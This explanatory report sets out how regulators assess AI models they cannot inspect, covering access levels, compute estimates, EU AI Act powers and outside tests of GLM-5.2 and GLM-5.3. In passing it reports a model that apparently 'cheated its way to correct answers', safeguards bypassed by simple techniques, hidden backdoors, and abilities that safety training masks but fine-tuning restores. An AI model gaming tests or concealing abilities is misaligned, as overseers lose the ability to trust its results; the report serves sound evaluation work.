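# How regulators can assess AI models they cannot inspect

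## What an outside assessor can and cannot see

Governments sometimes have to judge an AI model without help from the company that built it, because the company is abroad, unwilling, or under no duty to answer questions. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released a language model, GLM-5.2, and said its coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two models from the American company Anthropic. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own cloud servers and gave it a private programming test that CAISI had written. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored well below Claude Opus 4.6 on that test. Claude Opus 4.6 is older than both models Z.ai had named.

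Z.ai's statement may have been true, because it concerned "standard coding benchmarks", which are public, so any developer can prepare for them. The gap also varies widely between tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.8, at 91.4% against 90.9%, but on the private programming test GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. That spring, CAISI had found DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, level with a model about eight months old, while the developer's figures put it level with models about two months old. CAISI found both gaps because it could run the models, and nobody could have found them by reading the developers' announcements.

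### How developers build a model and how others measure it

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to predict text. Its input and output are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3*, its download page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters, called the active parameters. The total number of parameters determines how much memory a computer needs to hold the model, while the number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic each token requires.

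Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on worked examples, on ratings of its answers, and on tasks that a program can mark automatically (reinforcement learning). The model learns to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests during post-training.

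The usual measure of the whole effort is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into it. The unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. Take an invented model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text. Its training compute is

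6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 475 years to do this much computation, and 10,000 such chips would take about 17 days. The amount also matters legally, because some laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

To measure what a finished model can do, assessors use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For tasks that take many steps, they also need a scaffold, the software that passes the task to the model, carries out its commands and returns the results. The scaffold can affect the score as much as the model does, as Japan's AI Safety Institute found when it tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known security flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model has to write code that exploits each flaw, for a score between 0 and 16. As the Japanese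 news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61, below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. According to the logs, GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute then changed three settings, which controlled how the scaffold returned the model's earlier reasoning to it and whether the scaffold explicitly requested the reasoning mode. With the same weights and tasks, GLM-5.3 now averaged 8.34, nearly fourteen times its first score, and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37. The institute could not establish which of the three changes caused the improvement.

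### Four degrees of access

An assessor can examine a model most fully when the developer has released its weights. Anyone with enough hardware can count the parameters, choose every setting, repeat a test as often as the budget allows, watch the model's internal activity and even train it further. The developer does not see the test questions and cannot swap the model partway through. But the released files contain very little information about how the model was trained. Finlayson (2026), in *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Most models that worry governments are not fully open, so an assessor who downloads one still has to estimate how much text and compute were used to train it.

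Many models are closed, meaning that outsiders can reach them only through an API, the interface by which a program sends prompts to a hosted model and gets its output back. The assessor sees the text, the price and speed of the service, and sometimes the probabilities the model gave to each token. The assessor can also infer a few hidden settings from the output. In Finlayson's example, a model asked repeatedly for a random letter of the alphabet only ever produces the same five letters, so the provider has probably restricted it to its five most likely tokens at each step.

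The assessor cannot be sure, however, which model is answering. In September 2024 a developer announced a model called Reflection 70B as the best open-source model in the world. Three days later, as Finlayson recounts, a user alleged that its API was serving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an added prompt, and that a filter was deleting the word "claude" from the answers. Sometimes the developer's name is missing too. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a model called Ox Alpha became popular on OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, before Z.ai confirmed that it was a smaller version of GLM-5.3.

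When a company uses a model only internally, outsiders cannot query it. They have to rely on what the company publishes about the model, what employees and business partners disclose, and visible signs of large-scale training, such as chip purchases, buildings, electricity use and spending. The company chooses both the tasks and which results to publish, so the published results show the model at its best.

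In the hardest case, an assessor only suspects that a model exists and has only physical and financial evidence of what a developer could have built. If the assessor knows a data centre's power capacity, they can estimate the most training compute its owner could have used there in a year. They can't tell from this whether the owner used it all on one model, or for training at all, because the same chips can also serve customers.

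A model can move from one of these situations to another within weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company needed time to strengthen its controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). During those two weeks, an outside assessor could at most have queried the model. Assessors plan around such dates. The UK AI Security Institute, which had tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, intended to test the Chinese model Kimi K3 on the same basis once its developer had released the weights.

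### Capability and training scale

A regulator may want to know a model's capability, meaning what it can do, and its training scale, meaning how many parameters it has, how much data it learned from and how much compute its training took. The regulator cannot safely measure whichever is easier and deduce either from the other for a particular model, even though bigger training runs have generally produced more capable models over the years.

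GLM-5.3 shows why an assessor cannot infer a model's capability from its scale. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training. By Z.ai's figures, the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and the score on Terminal Bench 3.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 4.6% to 28.3%. The Japanese institute's corrected runs on ExploitBench gave similar scores of 21.0% and 52.1%. An assessor who judged the two models by their parameters and pre-training would have rated them equal. The extra post-training must have raised the total compute, but an assessor cannot tell by how much from the size of the files.

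A model can score high without a large training run. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation) and get much of the ability for a fraction of the compute. Better data and better methods also reduce the compute needed, and if the test questions were in the training data, the score may reflect memory. Scores also depend on how long the model may reason before it answers. GLM-5.3 has three settings for this (low, high and max), all using the same weights. An assessor who needs to know both a model's ability and its training compute therefore has to collect separate evidence for each.

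### The main assessors

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Secretary of Commerce re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. It has since taken the name *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which heads NIST's page, but the assessments of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro carry the older name. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests, among other things, whether models can carry out long attacks on simulated computer networks. Japan's AI Safety Institute is part of the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and is the only one of these four with regulatory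 powers. Outside government, the research group Epoch AI estimates training compute, chip stocks and data-centre capacity from public evidence. METR, a research nonprofit, measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long those tasks take humans.

Some of these bodies have an interest in the results. The US president has instructed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and CAISI is also tasked with helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced an earlier evaluation in September 2025, the Secretary of Commerce took the findings as proof that "American AI dominates". This is a reason to ask how CAISI chose its tests, though not to throw out its measurements. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, which removes the easiest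 way to tilt a result. Rival companies also publish assessments. In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never got past those of Anthropic's own safeguarded models. A reader would want someone outside Anthropic to repeat that comparison.

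### The case against black-box testing

All of this assumes that an outsider's evidence can be good enough, but Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that much of it cannot be. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access covers everything inside the model and lets the auditor retrain it, which is called fine-tuning. They also introduce outside-the-box access, which covers the developer's records, including training data, methods, source code and internal test results. The table summarizes what they say each type of access allows.

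| Technique | Through an API | With the weights | With the developer's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets and hand-written attacks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by token probabilities | Only if the API returns them | Yes | No |
| Attacks calculated from the model's internals | No | Yes | No |
| Study of internal activity | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning | Only if the provider offers it | Yes | No |
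| Checks of training data and methods | No | No | Yes |

A model accepts so many possible inputs that an auditor can try only a tiny share of them and has to guess which ones matter. The auditor can therefore miss rare failures, including backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. Although a query can reveal a failure, no finite number of queries can show that the model has none unless the auditor makes further assumptions about it.

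An auditor who tests a system through an API cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. This matters a great deal if the weights later leak, because whoever obtains them will have the model without the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

An auditor who has the model's weights can do more than query it. Safety training often hides a dangerous ability without removing it, and fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples can bring the ability back, so an auditor who can fine-tune the model can test for it. Casper and colleagues also describe a model that may flatter its users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations in which the model did or did not do this. An auditor with access to the model's internal activity can check whether that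 activity represents a user as conservative or liberal. If it does not, the model has nothing to base the flattery on. Casper and colleagues admit that methods for reading internal activity are still imperfect.

The paper surveys techniques and does not measure how much more an auditor finds in practice with access to the weights. It acknowledges that some black-box attacks on language models compete with white-box ones, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks. So the claim that deeper access helps is well supported, but the size of the advantage is less clear, especially for an assessor who wants to know how capable a model is and doesn't need to explain its mistakes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it works on any kind of model and shows how the system will behave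 in use. The two positions are compatible, but they leave open which questions require more than black-box access.

Casper and colleagues propose addressing developers' fears of leaks with special research interfaces, secure rooms on the company's premises, and confidentiality rules borrowed from financial auditing. These all require a developer that cooperates or a law that compels it to. Without either, an assessor gets white-box access only when a developer releases the weights, and almost never gets the records. Even with the weights, an assessor may not use all the access they provide. CAISI had the weights of GLM-5.2 and could have removed the model's trained refusals, but it tested the model with them in place and noted that its results were therefore a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse it. For several of the American models in the comparison, CAISI used versions that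 the public cannot get, with the outer layer of safeguards switched off.

How much the objection matters depends on what the assessor is trying to show. One working attack is enough to show that a model can write attack code. In seven of the Japanese institute's 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 got a vulnerable engine to run arbitrary code, though the test environment lacked a real browser's other defences. Showing that a model cannot write such code is far harder. The institute warned that failure under one set of conditions does not prove that the ability is missing. If it had stopped at its first score of 0.61, it would have ranked GLM-5.3 below the model that GLM-5.3 replaced.

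## Deciding what has to be established, and under what powers

How much evidence an assessor needs depends on what the regulator will use it for, so the first step is to choose a question. The regulator usually wants to know whether a model crosses a legal line, whether it is dangerous in a particular field such as cyberattack, or how it compares with familiar models, and answering one of these questions rarely answers another.

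### The error each question allows

Where the law sets a threshold in training compute, as the EU does at 10²⁵ FLOP, the assessor needs a figure for the model's compute, but a rough one is often enough. Suppose an outside estimate is 10²⁶ FLOP and could be wrong by a factor of three either way. The lowest plausible figure is then 3.3 × 10²⁵, which is still over the threshold. With the same uncertainty, an estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁵ could mean the true figure is on either side of the threshold, so the regulator needs either better evidence or a rule for doubtful cases.

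If an assessor gets a model to do something dangerous even once, that shows the model is capable of it. A failed attempt is weak evidence that the model is incapable unless the assessor tried hard. The regulator should therefore decide beforehand how much expert time, computing budget and tool access make a fair attempt, because the assessor would otherwise be tempted to stop at whichever result looks convenient.

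A comparison does not need accurate absolute scores. If a test setup lowers every model's score by a tenth, their ranking stays the same. But a setup often affects models differently. The changes to the Japanese institute's scaffold greatly increased GLM-5.3's score but raised GLM-5.2's by only a fifth. An assessor who wants a fair comparison has to find good settings for each model separately.

### The compute line in the EU AI Act

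The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, includes a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The invented model in the previous section, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be below this threshold, but training it on 17 trillion tokens of text instead of 10 trillion would put it just above.

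Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model meets the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, so the Commission may learn of a model before it is trained. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

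They let a provider use any estimation method that, in its best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A provider that reports 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used anything from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, the model could be on either side of the 10²⁵ threshold. This allowance is for companies that hold the records of their own training runs, while outsiders' estimates have much wider margins of error.

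The guidelines also settle what belongs in the total, which is more than the main training run.

| Include | May leave out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety testing |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples later thrown away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any earlier weights merged into the model | Training the larger "parent" model in distillation |
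| As a general rule, other compute that adds to the model's abilities | Failed experiments, and training the separate models that score answers |

An outsider can see little of the left-hand column. If a developer generated 100 samples and trained on the best 10, all 100 count toward the legal total, but only the developer knows about the other 90. An estimate based on a model's parameters and pre-training text (a later section covers the arithmetic) therefore tends to fall below that total. This makes it better evidence that a model is over the legal threshold than that it is under.

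The compute test in the right-hand column can entirely miss a small but very capable distilled model, because the compute used to train the model it was distilled from does not count towards its total.

The Commission also treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. On this reading, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share a base, are one model with a cumulative compute total. A regulator who found the earlier version below the compute threshold would have to check again for the later one.

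### When the provider does not notify

All of this relies on the provider coming forward. If it doesn't, Article 52 allows the Commission to designate a model once it "becomes aware" of the risk, without specifying how. The provider may also face a fine for failing to notify. Separately, the Commission can designate a model that is below the compute threshold but has equivalent capabilities or impact, which can include the distilled model. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists criteria from Annex XIII of the Act, including the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the training compute and the kinds of input and output.

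The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. *Article 90* allows the panel to send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must give reasons and a contact point for the provider, and may include information the panel has gathered itself. The panel's *Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires votes from at least half the members plus one, which is 31 of the current 60.

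Next, under *Article 91*, the Commission can ask the provider for its documentation and anything else needed to judge compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the whole system and notes that a provider can be fined for not answering or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, *Article 92* allows it to evaluate the model through an API or by other means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand the weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's own staff have. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off logging so that the provider does not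 learn the test questions. In law, this is the white-box access that Casper and colleagues wanted for auditors, together with some of the developer's records.

The amount of proof needed rises as a case moves from an alert to a fine. A reason to suspect is enough for an alert. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that holds up at first sight. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. An outside estimate too weak to support a fine may still justify an alert or a request for information, which can produce the evidence the outsider lacked.

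### How a provider can contest the finding

A provider that notifies the European Commission about a model can argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on safeguards, because a model that needs them still poses the risk. It can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, a standard the Commission expects to rise over time, so a dispute about compute can become a comparison of capabilities. The provider is expected to support its case with benchmark results and is strongly advised to add the parameter count and the amount of training data, two figures that outside assessors try to estimate.

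When the Commission designates a model under the Annex XIII criteria, the provider can ask for a reassessment only after six months and with new reasons. In proceedings that may end in a fine, the provider gets the documents cited in the preliminary findings, although the Commission can restrict confidential material to the provider's outside lawyers and experts. An assessor should expect hostile specialists to check the calculations, and should record each assumption when making it.

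### The powers in force since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission could designate models from that date. Its powers to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines began on August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

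The AI Omnibus, an amending law that the EU adopted in June 2026, did not move these dates. It postponed the main rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, but kept the AI Office's enforcement powers on schedule, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It also widened the Office's remit, giving it sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Omnibus left the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged.

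Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, adds that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups and several researchers point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including compute figures. If they are right, the EU needs outside estimates even for companies that answer every request.

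### Testing without the developer in the United States

CAISI has no comparable powers over Chinese developers and has not needed them, because it has tested models whose weights anyone can download. In August, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 (CNAS, 2026). No legal threshold governs this work, so CAISI can focus on how dangerous the models are and how they compare with others, and set aside training compute.

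Speed is a weakness. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment 22 days later, on July 8, when anyone who wanted the model could already have obtained it. The workload is also growing. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), which treats Chinese AI as a serious threat to US national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models in the American economy. The committees requested documents and briefings from companies that use the models (Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor) and reviewed internal evaluation records. Any regulator can do the same. A developer in Beijing may ignore a letter from Washington, but its American customers are under US jurisdiction,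 and some of them will have tested the model on real work before buying.

The committees' most important finding for testing is that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If so, a good benchmark score is poor evidence that a model is safe to install. The recommendations come under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, penalizing the illicit extraction of American models' abilities, and setting durable rules with allies. The chairmen also write in their foreword that it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. That claim rests partly on tests by an American competitor, so it is a good one for a government assessor to check.

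The American approach works only while developers keep releasing weights. In July 2026 CNAS pointed to a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to their best models. One option was to ban public release altogether.

### Terms of service, blocked regions and absent developers

Without the weights or a legal power, an assessor has to use the API as an ordinary customer, under the provider's terms of service. These terms commonly forbid reverse engineering and attempts to get around safeguards, which make up a good part of an assessor's work. The provider can close the account halfway through a test, or sue. Before the first query, the regulator's lawyers should read the terms and decide whether a statute overrides them, whether to ask permission, and whether to drop the riskiest tests. For an open-weight model,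 the regulator can avoid the API by running its own copy, though the licence still applies.

A provider can also refuse customers from the regulator's country. The regulator could then test the model through a partner agency in a country that the provider does serve. This is slower than using a proxy server and a false name, but safer. Evidence gathered through a proxy and a false name would be awkward to defend, because the House committees' report accuses Chinese developers of using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models.

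In the EU, blocking can also change who is responsible. The AI Act applies to providers wherever they are based, and uploading a model to a public download site counts as putting it on the EU market if people there can get it. But if a developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU, and another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, the European Commission treats the second company as the model's provider. This gives the regulator a nearby company to question, but that company may know almost nothing about how the model was trained.

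A foreign provider must normally appoint a representative in the EU before it puts a model on the market. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from this and from keeping the technical documentation that the AI Office could request, unless the model has systemic risk. So a foreign developer that says it trained its open-weight model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP may have no EU representative and no documentation to hand over. The Commission may then need an outside estimate of the training compute to show that the developer should have had both.

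European data-protection authorities have already dealt with an uncooperative developer. *DeepSeek One Year Later* recounts that Italy's regulator banned DeepSeek in January 2025 after finding its reply to a request for information inadequate. That June, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (2025) declared DeepSeek's transfers of user data to China unlawful. The commissioner could rely on DeepSeek's own website to establish what data the service collected, and the company had failed to provide convincing evidence that the data was protected. Neither authority had to inspect the model, because the law put the burden of proof on the company. The AI Act's compute presumption shifts the burden in a similar way once the regulator has shown that a model exceeds the compute threshold. But both actions were against an online service, and an order to withdraw an open-weight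 model will not remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

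## Running a released model on the regulator's own machines

A regulator that wants to test a downloaded model can follow CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, whose appendix lists most of the choices that can change a score.

### Files, precision and settings

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and sent no questions to Z.ai's service or any other company hosting the model. A developer can replace files without changing their names, so an assessor should also save a checksum of the files, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes.

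The next choice is numerical precision, the number of bits that store each parameter. CAISI could have used a version with 16 bits per parameter (FP16) or one with 8 (FP8). Storing the numbers in fewer bits, called quantization, saves memory and time but can make the model less accurate. GLM-5.2 has the same base as GLM-5.3, so it has about 753 billion parameters. The weights therefore take up

753 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 1,506 GB in FP16, or 753 × 10⁹ × 1 byte = 753 GB in FP8.

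The H200, one of three types of Nvidia chip that CAISI used, has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 GB. The FP8 version fits on one such server, leaving 375 GB for the text the model is working on. The FP16 version needs two servers.

CAISI gave a different reason for choosing FP8. A listing on OpenRouter suggested that Z.ai served customers that version. FP8 is the right choice for testing what users get, but an assessor who wants to know the most the model can do should also try the FP16 version on a sample of tasks.

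CAISI then used Z.ai's recommended settings for how much text the model can take in, how long its answers can be, how randomly it chooses each token, and what instructions start every conversation. CAISI set the model to think for as long as it could and followed Z.ai's advice on keeping its earlier reasoning available between steps. Japan's AI Safety Institute later had to correct three settings for GLM-5.3, two of which also concerned keeping earlier reasoning available.

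Some mistakes produce no error message. According to *GLM-5.3*, the software treats any unrecognized value of the model's reasoning setting as "max". An assessor who mistypes "low" will measure the model at full effort and report the result as low effort.

The wording of the prompt also affects scores. For mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt format from Z.ai in which the model gives an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 points lower without this format. Using it, the model scored 98.6% on a set of 30 competition problems and ranked third of the five models compared, but even a five-point drop would have put it last.

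### Reproducing a published score

Before running its own tests, CAISI repeated two that Z.ai had already reported: GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. Its results matched Z.ai's, which made a serious set-up error unlikely and showed that the FP8 version had lost little accuracy.

Both of these tests consist of single questions with short answers, so they can't reveal a fault that appears only when the model works through many steps. An assessor should also reproduce an agent test. The Japanese institute's faulty first run of GLM-5.3 scored under 4% of the maximum, while Z.ai had published 54.4%. Ordinary differences in method could hardly explain a gap that large.

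A mismatch can mean that the assessor made a mistake or that the developer exaggerated, and the logs usually help to tell which. 日本時事新聞 reports that in the institute's first run, the logs contained the model's reasoning for just 6.4% of its exchanges. After the institute corrected the settings, the model's calls to the scoring tool rose from 19 to 181. If the logs had shown the model repeatedly submitting attacks that failed, the institute would have had reason to doubt Z.ai's figure.

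### The scaffold and the token budget

For tasks with many steps, CAISI used the standard ReAct agent in Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The model reasons about the task, calls a tool (to run a command, for example), reads the result and repeats until it submits an answer or uses up its budget. A simple scaffold like this treats all models alike but may not show the best each can do. Z.ai ran most of its own agent tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding tool. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing real software, tend to be lower than other assessors', and thinks differences in instructions, scaffold and budget are the likely cause.

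CAISI measures the budget in weighted tokens. Output tokens count in full. Unique input tokens, which count each piece of text once, have a weight of 23%, and total input tokens, which count the text again each time the model reads it, have a weight of 2%. The total grows quickly because a scaffold normally sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If a conversation grows steadily to 340,000 tokens, the model reads 170,000 on average per step, and after 118 steps it has read 20 million. The cost of such an attempt could be:

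| Kind of token | Number | Weight | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 40,000 | 100% | 40,000 |
| Unique input | 300,000 | 23% | 69,000 |
| Total input | 20,000,000 | 2% | 400,000 |
| Sum | | | 509,000 |

CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified, so this attempt would run out just before the end. Rereading accounts for almost four-fifths of the weighted tokens it uses. If the scaffold shortened the older parts of the conversation and halved the rereading, the same work would use 309,000. Because the effect of the budget depends on how the scaffold handles the conversation, an assessor should report both.

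CAISI allowed twice as many weighted tokens, 1 million, for a set of hacking puzzles and for PortBench, its private test in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. On ExploitBench, it instead limited the model to 300 messages per task.

A time limit gives faster models more tokens to think with. On ExploitGym, another test of writing attack code, Z.ai reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model solved 105 of 869 tasks with two hours for each and 130 with six hours. Z.ai calculated the time using each model's usual speed, which was 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for its Chinese rival Kimi K3. In two hours of uninterrupted writing, GLM-5.3 could produce 828,000 tokens and Kimi K3 only 288,000. A time limit can still be reasonable, because an attacker in a hurry would care about speed.

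### Running the tests

CAISI ran public tests alongside the private PortBench. It gave a standard error for each score, a measure of how far the score might move by chance. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, with a standard error of 4.5 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.8%, with a standard error of 5.4. The standard error of the difference is

√(4.5² + 5.4²) ≈ 7.0 points.

The two models were only 2.1 points apart, too close for the test to show which was better. Claude Opus 4.8 was 19 points ahead of GLM-5.2, more than three times the standard error of that difference. A common rule of thumb is to rely on a difference only if it is at least about twice its standard error.

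A test can also be too easy. All five models in CAISI's comparison scored at least 95% on each of the three mathematics tests, so these results are little help in judging which model is better at mathematics. Their main use is to confirm that GLM-5.2 was working properly.

### Five measurements of GLM-5.3

Four outside assessors published results for GLM-5.3 within eleven weeks of Z.ai's announcement of the model. CAISI published on September 17, 2026, Anthropic on September 29, the security research firm Irregular in late October, and Japan's AI Safety Institute on October 30. Irregular's results appear in Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, and in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), which also reports Anthropic's figures.

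| Assessor | Test | Attempts | GLM-5.3's result | Another model's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (developer) | ExploitBench | Three rounds, pooled | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench | Best of three | About 61% | GLM-5.2, in July: 21.4% |
| Anthropic (competitor) | Writing working attacks on software flaws | Share of all attempts | 12% | Mythos: 14% |
| Irregular | Attacks on simulated networks | Completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a different set |
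| Japan's institute | ExploitBench | One | 52.1% | Claude Opus 4.8: 32.6% |

Three of the five used ExploitBench, and their results are nine points apart. The number of attempts explains part of the gap. The Japanese institute gave the model one attempt per task, while CAISI took the best of three, according to 日本時事新聞. A model that succeeds at a task 30% of the time will succeed at least once in three independent attempts about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³).

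The scaffold may explain why CAISI's figure is higher than Z.ai's, since Z.ai used Claude Code and CAISI had used its own version of the benchmark for GLM-5.2. Extra attempts do not explain the difference. Z.ai combined everything the model achieved on a task across three "revisions", which appear to be repeat runs, and this gives a score at least as high as taking the best run.

The increase from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is more certain than either model's exact score. All three assessors found that the score more than doubled, although CAISI's figures come from two separate assessments that may have used different settings. CAISI's score was lower than Z.ai's for the older model and higher for the newer one, so neither assessor's set-up seems to have consistently produced higher scores.

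The Japanese institute also found GLM-5.3 well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced of five attack levels in eight tasks, while Opus 4.8 reached it in one. But the institute reran only the two GLM models after correcting its settings, and kept an earlier score for Opus 4.8. CAISI had measured Opus 4.8 at 38.1%, more than five points above the institute's figure. GLM-5.3 would be about 14 points ahead even with CAISI's figure for Opus 4.8, so the ranking is probably right.

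Anthropic's result calls for more caution because Anthropic competes with Z.ai. Anthropic had restricted access to its own Mythos models for fear of misuse, and the finding that a freely downloadable rival is nearly as capable at attacks supports that policy. The finding also helps sell closed models, though it is awkward for a company that wants to appear far ahead.

Anthropic's figures of 12% and 14% seem to conflict with Z.ai's own launch figures. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, give ExploitBench scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. Anthropic probably compared GLM-5.3 with an older model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues discuss by name. In July, CAISI had scored Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, close to the results that others later got for GLM-5.3. Anthropic's finding is therefore plausible, and a regulator could use it to support the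 government results, though it would be weak evidence alone.

How close GLM-5.3 looks to the best American models also depends on which part of an attack a test covers. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws and confirm them, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, where the model is given the flaw and has to produce the attack, GLM-5.3 was far behind.

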